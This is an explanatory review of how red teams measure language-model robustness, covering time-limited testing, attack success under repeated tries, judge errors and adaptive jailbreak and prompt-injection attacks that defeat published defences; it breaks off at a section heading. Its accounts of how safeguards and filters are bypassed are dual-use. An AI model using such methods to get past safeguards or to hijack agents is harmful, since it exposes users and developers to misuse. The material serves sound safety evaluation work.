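# The effort gap between time-limited red teams and persistent attackers on language models

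## What does a time-limited red team measure?

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security, and AI companies now apply it to large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) before releasing them. The attackers may be people or programs, and they almost always work under limits on time, money, queries or staff that are set in advance.

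People who attack a model after its release have no time limit. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with protections against dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, includes interim findings from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models. UK AISI had a "compressed testing window". Its staff found a partial way past the protections within a few hours, extended it over roughly two more days, and were still working on it when the model came out. After that, anyone with an account could try. Anthropic later said that by June 12 the US government knew of a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed the protections and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered another claimed bypass, which Anthropic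 rejected. The question is how much a few days of testing before release could reveal about attacks in the months after it.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse, run separate programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitor traffic, and ban accounts. In 2025 Anthropic also listed among its safeguards a bounty for reported breaks, contractors who watch public forums and black markets for leaked techniques, and plans for rapid response. Some safeguards act within a second and others over weeks, so a short red team exercise mostly tests the fast ones.

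A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for only one task, but a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Testers worry more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't have to start over for each request. There is no agreed threshold for "most". Anthropic's June card requires that the method unblock most or all cyber tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines strong universal jailbreaks as those that extract forbidden information about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

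Prompt injection is a different kind of attack because the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions make the model act against its user's wishes. The attacker may never open an account with the developer.

### What effort consists of

When people say that a model "took a lot of effort" to break, they may mean elapsed time, expert hours, queries, computing power, money, skill or access. Two attacks can easily match on one of these measures and differ on another. For example, ten people working for four days put in as many hours as one person working for forty, but only the lone attacker can use a technique published in the fifth week. A longer campaign also gives the developer more time to notice the attacker and close the account.

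Query counts can mislead too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models. One attack went through about 128,000 candidates per request (250 rounds of optimisation with 512 candidates in each) but submitted only one final response for scoring. Counting only scored responses would make this attack appear to take no more effort than asking once.

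An attack can involve at least two kinds of skill. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks separates expertise in the harmful domain (would the output help a professional hacker, or only a beginner?) from expertise in handling language models. It also scores how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, which may take five minutes to copy even if a specialist needed months to find it.

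The tester's level of access changes the problem most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access includes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A privileged tester may also get documentation or a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual refusals. When a model's weights are public, UK AISI found that attackers can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off the surrounding filters, and the developer cannot patch a copy it doesn't host. Hours or queries measured against a hosted service therefore don't carry over to an open-weight release of the same model.

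The same attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, can describe a model that an amateur could break within days or one that resists nearly everyone, depending on how much effort the testers made. In an invented example, two teams each report an ASR of 10% on 100 requests. The first is a student with an ordinary account who tries one publicly known jailbreak once per request and finishes in an afternoon. The second is five specialists with three weeks, an interface that shows which filter stopped them, and a program that makes 1,000 tries on every request. If every request were equally hard and every try independent, the student's result would imply a one-in-ten chance of success per try, and fifty tries would break more than 99% of requests. The specialists' result would imply a chance of about one in 9,500 per try.

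### How long the tests last and what testers get

Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors often have only days and seldom more than a few weeks, whereas certification in aviation and nuclear power takes months. Assessors have rarely gained access more than a few weeks before a model's launch. Most get only black-box access and a fraction of the developer's computing budget. They also face tight limits on query rates, software faults that appear only after hours of running, and models that change in the middle of a test.

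Anthropic's cards give unusually specific budgets. The table compares figures for cybersecurity safeguards from the June card with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1.

| Testers | Budget | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, June | A few hours, then about two days; unfinished at release | Final launch version of the safeguards |
| Public bounty, June | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | An older model with similar safeguards; no programmatic access |
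| Private bounty, June | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 itself; vetted participants, short programme |
| Trajectory Labs, June | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | Mostly an older model with similar safeguards |
| 10a Labs, June | About 20 hours | One ransomware task |
| Trajectory Labs, September | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | Fable 5.1 |
| 10a Labs, September | Over 6,700 prompts, manual and automated | Fable 5.1 |
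| Anthropic's automated attacker, September | Up to 400 calls per session | Told when blocked; may rewind and try again |

The test conditions matter as much as the totals. Bounty participants could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and Anthropic said both restrictions limited its confidence. Its own automated attacker could rewind, as a real attacker could by starting over. Several of the testers worked on an older model behind similar classifiers as a stand-in. The company's 2025 evidence had also come partly from large-scale red teaming of earlier classifier versions, alongside tests of release candidates.

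Privileges can distort a test in the other direction. A tester whose account is exempt from rate limits and bans can probe the model thoroughly, but learns little about whether the developer would have caught an ordinary customer doing the same. Brundage and colleagues point out that testing the model and testing the developer's ability to detect misuse need opposite arrangements. A single exercise is therefore unlikely to do both well.

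Time limits also affect which harms people test for. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six early red-teaming exercises and found that crowds with limited time kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce, which could leave harder ones untested. Subject experts, who had looser limits on time and computing, explored their chosen risks in more detail. A low count of findings in a difficult area may just mean that nobody had time to test it.

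Governments have begun to ask for outside testing or to do it themselves. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that the code requires independent external evaluation, including after a model reaches the market, as long as signatories can find qualified assessors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Brundage and colleagues cite this work and UK AISI's as examples of deeper access than most assessors get, but none of the deeper arrangements they know of has included access to the models' weights.

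Some testing is no longer tied to model launches. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, in work that OpenAI described as ongoing and separate from any individual launch. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Retesting shows whether known jailbreaks are still blocked, but only the new rounds can find others.

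### Three ways to put a number on robustness

The usual measure is the success rate at N attempts, where N is the number of tries allowed on each request. As Nguyen and colleagues define it, a request counts as broken if at least one of its responses passes the judge, so the rate is a share of requests and not of responses. The choice of N can decide which attack looks stronger. On one model they found attack A ahead of attack B by 64% to 32%. When they cut A from as many as 25 responses to 5 and raised B from 1 to 5, B led by 66% to 16%. (They also cut the number of separate searches that A ran, so the difference in tries is not the whole explanation.)

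OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, a big improvement over 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But estimating a persistent attacker's odds would require knowing how many tries lay behind each request and whether the remaining 8.5% were the same requests every time. A success rate also omits how much harm an answer could do and how much skill and computing power went into getting it.

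The number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak is closer to what a defender wants to know. Anthropic similarly expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI uses this measure, and found a roughly fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart. But the measure leaves out work done before the test. The faster of those two breaks used a publicly known weakness, so its time omits the work of whoever discovered it, and neither time includes the years the testers spent developing their skills. Each figure also comes from one team's search on one occasion, and another team might have found a jailbreak sooner by luck. UK AISI warned against reading its June result on Fable 5 as a measure of relative robustness, because its staff had spent part of the testing period adapting their methods to long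 tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Measuring the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak would put labour, queries and computing on one scale. Forty hours at $150 an hour plus $4,000 of model usage comes to $10,000, which a defender can compare with what an attacker stands to gain. But this calculation assumes that every resource can be bought. A criminal may be unable to hire the expert at any wage, while a hobbyist may put in the same forty hours for fun. Computing prices also change, so a dollar figure needs a date. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting resources separately from success, since a single combined score hides which resources led to the success.

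### When the judge is wrong

Once attempts run into the thousands, people can't read all the answers, so a program has to classify them as successes or failures. Nguyen and colleagues show how much the measured success rate depends on that program. For one family of attacks, based on translation, the success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model that checked whether answers were specific and convincing. Many responses had translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor helpful. In another experiment, they gave a model 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each. The success rate was 100% with the phrase-matching judge, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with the language-model judge, and about 42% with an informal reading by hand.

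Extra attempts multiply a judge's false alarms. Suppose it wrongly marks a failed response as a success with probability f, independently each time. The chance that K failed tries produce at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)^K

If f is 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm on a request is 1% after one try, 39.5% after 50 and above 99% after 500. A judge that seems excellent on individual responses could therefore report, after 50 tries per request, that the attack succeeded on about two in five requests when it succeeded on none. Keeping that chance to 5% over 1,000 tries would require a false alarm rate of only about one in 20,000. Real errors are seldom independent. If a judge makes the same mistake on similar answers, false successes are concentrated in fewer requests and the formula overstates the problem. If the attack program uses the judge's score to choose its next move,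 it may learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and the formula understates the problem.

This problem is worse when successes are rare. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those while raising false alarms on 1% of the rest, about eleven of every twelve responses it flags will be false alarms. The obvious remedy is to check flagged responses again. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covered hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful aims, had a panel of three models vote again on every apparent success. Three independent judges with 1% false-alarm rates would produce a wrong majority on only about 0.03% of failures, which brings the 39.5% down to around 1.5%. Models with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Rechecking apparent successes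 also doesn't recover the true ones that the first judge missed, and for a well-defended model a single missed success could be the red team's only finding.

Where the harm is a concrete action, testers can check whether it happened. Anthropic's automated attacker works in a sealed environment, where a program checks whether, for instance, files were encrypted. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as a success and which model to credit. In September, Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's reviewers judged that one was permitted work and that six others had produced no working exploit. The remaining four had produced one, but only with a second, weaker model doing part of the job. The count is 11 if success means a suspicious transcript, four if it means a working exploit by any means, as it would for an attacker with a subscription to both models, and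 zero if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone.

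## How does attack success grow with repeated attempts?

The student in the earlier example broke 10% of requests with one try on each, and would break nearly all of them with fifty tries on each if every request were equally hard. But if one request in ten breaks every time and the other nine never do, even fifty thousand tries on each will break only 10%. The student's result fits both cases. How fast success grows with repetition depends on how the chance of success is spread across requests, and most of the research on repeated attempts is about estimating that spread.

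### One request

Take a single request and suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the tries before. The chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The formula for a judge's false alarms also gives the chance that at least one of several attack attempts succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues work it out for p = 0.01, where the chance is 1% after one try and about 60% after 90. After 400 tries it is 98%. The chance that every try has failed decays exponentially, halving every 69 tries. A model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 therefore offers little protection against a program that can send it 400 times.

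Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. Attackers can add variation by altering the request. The formula fails without any variation, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026). In an early version of their experiment, the model ran with its randomness off and one attack sent the same text every time, so a hundred tries gave no more information than one. They reran the experiment and recommend checking how many of the responses are distinct. The formula also doesn't account for attackers who learn from each refusal, or for developers who close an attacker's account partway through the attempts.

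### Requests of unequal difficulty

The table compares two sets of requests with the same average success rate of 5.05% per try. In the mixed set, each try succeeds with probability 10% for half the requests and 0.1% for the other half. In the uniform set, the probability is 5.05% for every request.

| Tries per request | Easy half | Hard half | Mixed set | Uniform set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
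| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 82% | Nearly 100% |

Early successes come quickly because they come from the easy half. After 10 tries, only about a third of the easy requests remain unbroken, and hard ones make up 74% of what is left. After 100 tries, practically all the remaining requests are hard. The chance that the next try breaks a remaining request falls from 5.05% at the start to 2.7% after 10 tries and 0.1% after 100. Each request stays as hard as it was, but the chance falls because the easy ones have already been broken.

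This makes averages hard to use. The 5.05% average is far too low an estimate of what a repeat attacker can achieve. But putting it into the single-request formula gives an answer that is too high, because repeated attempts always leave more requests unbroken in a mix of easy and hard ones than in a uniform set with the same mean.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on the same open model, using 100 requests and 100 tries per request. One defence stopped 99.8% of tries and the other 95.6%. The attacker succeeded at least once on 12 requests against the first defence and 10 against the second, a difference too small to rank them. The rates imply about 23 successes spread over 12 requests in the first case and about 444 concentrated on 10 requests in the second. A defender who looked only at the average would have judged the first defence much stronger.

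Researchers can draw the whole curve from one run. If M tries on a request produced k successes, the chance that N tries chosen at random from those M include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes in 100 tries, for example, a random ten would include at least one success 19% of the time. Averaging over requests gives the success rate at every budget up to M. Going beyond M takes an assumption about the requests that have not broken yet.

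### How many exponentials make a power law

Real requests don't come in two neat kinds. A common assumption is that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is

p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b), the beta function, is the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1 and makes the total probability equal to one. The share of requests that survive N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral becomes B(a, b + N), and

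ASR(N) = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

For large N, the share of survivors is approximately [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a), where Γ is the gamma function (an extension of the factorial to non-integers). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this law in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* and calculate that it is accurate to about one percentage point from 20 tries onwards for the parameter values they usually see.

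This relationship is a power law. After N tries, most requests with p well above 1/N have broken and most with p well below 1/N have not, so the share still unbroken is roughly the share with p below 1/N. Near zero, the Beta density behaves like p^(a − 1), so this share shrinks like (1/N)^a.

The parameter a matters a great deal to an attacker. Consider one set of requests with a = 1 and b = 10, and another with a = 0.1 and b = 1. In both, the first try breaks 9.1% of requests. After 100 tries the attacker has broken 91% of the requests where a = 1 and only 40% where a = 0.1. After 1,000 tries the figures are 99% and 52%. Halving the survivors takes about twice as many tries when a = 1 and about a thousand times as many when a = 0.1. A small a means that many requests are nearly unbreakable, so gains come slowly. (One sentence in Feng and colleagues' paper states the opposite, but this is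 what their formula gives.)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses an apparent contradiction between earlier experiments, which found power laws in average success rates, and simple probability, which predicts that the failure rate for each request decays exponentially. The paper finds this exponential decay in the data for individual requests. It then proves that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law exactly when the density of p is a power of p near zero, as it is for the Beta distribution and several others. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of breaking above zero, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially.

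Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception in their data. Every request succeeded against it within the budget, which left no tail of very hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law would allow. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that power laws turn up so often because people who build benchmarks choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted a and b are specific to a particular list of requests, attack, model and judge. A value of a measured on one benchmark could be quite wrong for the requests that an actual attacker cares about.

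### What researchers have measured

The best-known early measurements come from models that are now two years old. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, named for an attacker who makes N tries and keeps the best result, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. They reviewed every apparent success by hand. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at least half on all eight models tested. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in plain words, worked for 0.6% of requests. A run of 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

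Much of the attacks' success came from chance. When the researchers sent a successful altered request again, it worked only about 20% of the time. But altering the requests also helped, and after 500 tries on text models, the success rate was between 3.5 and 22 times the rate from repeating the requests unchanged.

The researchers plotted −log(ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate. This value is close to the share of unbroken requests once the success rate nears 100%. On logarithmic axes the plots were roughly straight lines, which indicates a power law. Many models had similar slopes but quite different heights. GPT-4o's line bent slightly towards faster success, while the lines for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened out. They flattened because the program stopped working on a request when its automated judge reported a success. If a person later rejected that success, the request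 counted as unbroken even though it had never received its remaining tries.

In 2026, Feng and colleagues tested the same 159 requests using three kinds of attack on two models, with two automated judges scoring the results. At 1,000 tries, success ranged from 72% to 100% across the twelve combinations. The table compares some of their results on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, with those from 2024.

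| Source | Target and attack | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random alterations | 41% at 100 tries | 78% at 10,000 |
| Hughes and colleagues | GPT-4o, random alterations | 50% at 100 tries | 89% at 10,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations | 83% at 200 tries | 93% at 1,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, model trained to generate attacks | 67% at 200 tries | 75% at 1,000 |
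| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning model that rewrites requests | 84% at 20 tries | Over 99.9% at 1,000 |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the model trained to generate attacks did better than random alterations on the first try but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. Between 200 and 1,000 tries, the share of requests still unbroken fell by 56% with random alterations and by 25% with the trained model. The trained model is probably very good on some requests and nearly useless on others, which corresponds to a small value of a. A tester who compared the two attacks with a single try on each request would pick the trained model, even though it is weaker in a long campaign.

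A few hundred tries, which a program can easily make, can be enough to break most requests. In three of the combinations they tested, Feng and colleagues found that breaking 95% of requests took 223, 320 and 484 tries. These figures rely on automated judges, and the models were tested without the filters and account bans that surround a commercial service.

### Does the power law turn exponential?

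A power law is comparatively good for a defender, because each further gain requires a multiple of the effort the attacker has already made. Two groups of researchers disagree about whether it holds at large budgets.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with requests that carried added attack text. (They call the added text a prompt injection, although here the attacker is the user.) With plain requests, the share of failures fell as a power law. With strong attack text on small open models, it fell roughly as

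C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

Here C, ν and μ are constants, and the exponential factor e^(−μN) eventually outweighs the power law. Halder and colleagues attribute this to strong attack text raising the odds of a harmful answer on every request, including the safest. If even the safest request has some minimum probability of giving a harmful answer on each try, no group of nearly unbreakable requests remains to slow the attacker down. The mixed set in the earlier table has such a minimum, at 0.1%, so once the easy half is broken, the number of unbroken requests halves every 693 tries. On a stronger model, which they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, the same kind of attack did not produce the shift to exponential decline.

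Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and what the turn means. Biroli borrows from the physics of glass and treats each request as having a barrier that an attack must cross. If the barrier's effective height is E, a try succeeds with probability p = e^(−E). In this model, barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests, so p follows a log-normal distribution, which implies fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution. The exponent then rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of N.

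Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, making up to 10,000 tries at each of up to 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Ten times as many tries remove about a fifth of the surviving requests when the exponent is 0.1, and 99% when it is 2. A tester who fitted a fixed power law to the early part of this curve would have badly underestimated attack success at higher numbers of tries.

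The fitted estimates also imply that the chance of success per try can vary widely between requests. For a 3-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the typical chance is 4.6%, and about 95% of requests fall between 1.5% and 14%. For a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, the typical chance is 1.2%, but the range is about 0.04% to 41%. Biroli points out that a wide spread of barriers makes a model weaker against short attacks but stronger against long ones, because the easiest requests succeed quickly and the hardest keep failing after many tries.

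Biroli argues that any finite list of requests will produce the exponential turn, even if harder requests exist outside the list. A list of 400 has a hardest request. Once the attacker has made enough tries to have a good chance of breaking that request, it dominates the average, which then decays exponentially as it would for a single request. To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the data. The turn came earlier in smaller subsets and later in larger ones. If a genuine minimum probability caused the turn, adding requests would stop delaying it once the list was large enough.

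The choice of judge can also move the turn. When a judge mistakes failures for successes, even a nearly unbreakable request appears to have some chance of success per try, so the turn comes earlier. In Biroli's data on the 3-billion-parameter model, the turn came at about 100 tries with a lenient judge. With a stricter judge, it comes at around 20,000 tries according to the fitted law. People who audited a sample agreed with only 14% of the lenient judge's reported successes on that model, and with 79% of the stricter judge's. Under the stricter judge, up to 43 of 400 requests never broke in 10,000 tries, which is not enough to tell whether they are extremely hard to break or impossible.

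Biroli's explanation is the safer default for a benchmark with a few hundred requests, since it assumes only a finite list. But it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. Biroli did not rerun their experiments, and says the barrier model describes neither of the attack methods they used. Strong attack text could well raise the odds of success on every request, and a finite list could also cause the turn. Running the same strong attack on lists that grow from 400 requests to several thousand would help distinguish the two effects. The practical difference for a defender is smaller than the dispute suggests, because both accounts allow success at large budgets to grow faster than a fixed power law predicts.

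### Early successes on a curve that keeps rising

The June 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 seems at first to show that repeated attempts add little. Its later version, Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, adds Fable 5.1 and expands the panel of judges from three to five, at least four of whom must agree. Franco let an attacking model refine its approach over at most three steps, and 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1 came on the first step. (These totals differ from the 393 and 685 that the panel confirmed, so the proportions are safer to rely on than the counts.) Successes from a different iterative attack on Opus 4.8 were somewhat more spread out, but most still came in the first two rounds. Franco concludes that further refinement gives diminishing returns.

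A month later, Zhang and colleagues reported that repeating a known attack up to 100 times per request raised its success rate against one defended open model from 4.7% to 67%, or to 24% if only operationally useful answers count. The success rate was still rising at 100 attempts.

Both findings can be true, partly because the two studies counted attempts differently. Each of Franco's steps covers several candidate prompts, and later steps build on earlier refusals. Zhang and colleagues counted separate tries, none of which used the results of earlier ones. We can't infer from three refinement steps what would happen after a hundred or ten thousand tries. The studies also used different models, defences and attacks.

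Even a single curve shows both many early successes and a long later rise whenever requests differ in difficulty. In the mixed set, two thirds of the successes in 1,000 tries come within the first 100, yet the success rate still climbs from 55% to 82% over the remaining 900. Hughes and colleagues measured the same pattern. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of all successes came in the first 100 of 10,000 tries. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the remaining 9,900 tries still raised the success rate from 41% to 78%.

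About half of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came on the first step, but those 247 are only 3% of the 7,826 harmful aims in the study, and all 477 are only 6%. The other 94% had not succeeded after three steps, but three failures are about as likely for a request with a 0.1% chance of success per try as for one that can never succeed. Franco describes the models' deeper refusal behaviour as stable, which is a reasonable reading of a handful of steps but does not extend to thousands of tries.

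The slow part of the curve matters most when an attacker needs an answer to one particular request. If that request is among the unbroken 94%, the early successes on other requests don't help, and the attacker has to keep trying in the part of the curve that a short test barely reaches. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer is better off moving on to another request when progress slows.

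## What do automation, adaptation and computing power add?

An attacker who sends the same kind of attack ten thousand times gets more tries, but each request has the same chance of success. Changing the attack can raise that chance. In a static attack, the attacker settles everything in advance and ignores how the target responds, while in an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the method against the particular defence or adjusts it as responses come in.

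### Why a robustness figure can collapse

Suppose a defence leaves each of 100 requests with a 0.1% chance of success per try. A static attacker who makes 100 tries on each, 10,000 in all, breaks about ten requests. An adaptive attacker spends 60 tries on the first request, finds a weakness in the defence, and develops an attack that succeeds half the time. If that attack works equally well on the other 99 requests, five tries on each will break about 96 of them, for a total of 555 tries. The static attacker's success rate rises gradually with the number of tries, while the adaptive attacker's stays near zero and then jumps, because the same weakness in the defence affects all the requests.

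A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop someone who can try other attacks. It is weaker still if the developers trained the defence on similar attacks, because the rate then partly measures how well the defence learned its training examples.

OpenAI researchers isolated the effect of adapting by holding the number of queries constant. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, had one model attack another either through independent tries or through a sequence in which the attacker saw each result before writing the next attempt. More queries helped in both arrangements, but the sequence achieved a higher success rate for the same number, particularly at larger budgets. (The attacker's aim was to make a GPT-5-series model break its operator's instructions, which is easier to check than whether an answer is dangerous.)

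Attackers can also use what they learn from one target scenario in the next. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents that share notes and see each other's best attempts. They ran it on 100 scenarios, using Gemini 4 Argon to attack the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash with up to 150 queries per scenario. The attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started with no stored strategies and saved none, and in 95% when it could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios. A bounded test that restarts its attacker for every request would miss this gain.

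### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known demonstration of a collapse is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and other companies. The paper tests 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of them add protective instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

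The attackers came in four families. Gradient-based methods use the target model's internal calculations to choose small changes to the text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on scores from its earlier attempts. Search methods keep a collection of promising candidates and use a language model to vary them. Human attackers make up the fourth family. All four repeat a cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and trying again. The budgets were large. The search could make 800 queries per scenario, and the reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions of five rounds on each example.

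Ten of the 12 defences gave way at rates of 90% or more. One that trains the model on known attacks went from 2% under a static test to 96%. The exceptions were a filter called PIGuard, at 71%, and Data Sentinel, a secret-based defence that the attackers bypassed every time. (For Data Sentinel, the researchers measured how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task, which was over 80%, about the same as without the defence.)

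Knowing how the defence worked helped but was not essential. Against MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

The table shows the share of scenarios broken on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. "Fixed" is one standard attack from the benchmark, and "search" is the adaptive program.

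| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
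| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored zero in all eight rows, while the search scored between 47% and 81%. A tester with only the fixed attack could not have distinguished the eight arrangements from one another or from a perfect defence. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard appeared to solve the problem when tested with the fixed attack, but appeared to stop fewer than a third of attacks when tested with the search. PIGuard also reduced the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

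The choice of model often mattered more than the defence. With no defence, switching from Gemini-2.5 Pro to GPT-5 Mini cut the search's success rate by 25 percentage points. Of the defences on Gemini-2.5 Pro, only PIGuard cut it by more. The headline success rates of over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching don't hold on GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel searches would reach high rates there too.

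When the search succeeded within 800 queries, the median number it needed was 13 to 46 on Gemini-2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. These figures don't show the least effort an attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken at all. They assumed plenty of computing power and picked the attack they thought most likely to work.

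Most of the defences were academic proposals (Google's Model Armor is a commercial product), and the reported results are for each one alone. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but give no figures. They generally used each defence's original benchmark, so the rates for different defences may not be comparable. They left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted material. Such agents suit only some tasks, but their design would have blocked the attack in most scenarios.

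The study therefore gives stronger evidence against this way of testing than about how easily a commercial service can be broken. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another adaptive attacker, cites a study that also counts against it. In that study, attackers with full access to the model achieved success rates above 50% against all eight agent defences they tried.

### People against programs

The human attackers in the study came from an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, but did not know whether a defence was in place. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of them.

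This comparison favours the crowd. A scenario counted as broken if any of up to several hundred people broke it, whereas the program had a single run, and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two broke fewer than the program. Most human submissions failed. Only 0.2% to 0.3% worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, but the participants still beat that challenge.

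Programs have improved since. Wallace and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-5.1 using scenarios from another public competition, held in late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors' average success rate when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to attack other models, did better still.

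One comparison uses the best result from a crowd, while the other uses an average. A program can beat the average competitor and still miss an attack that one person in 500 would find. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

### Stronger models make stronger attackers

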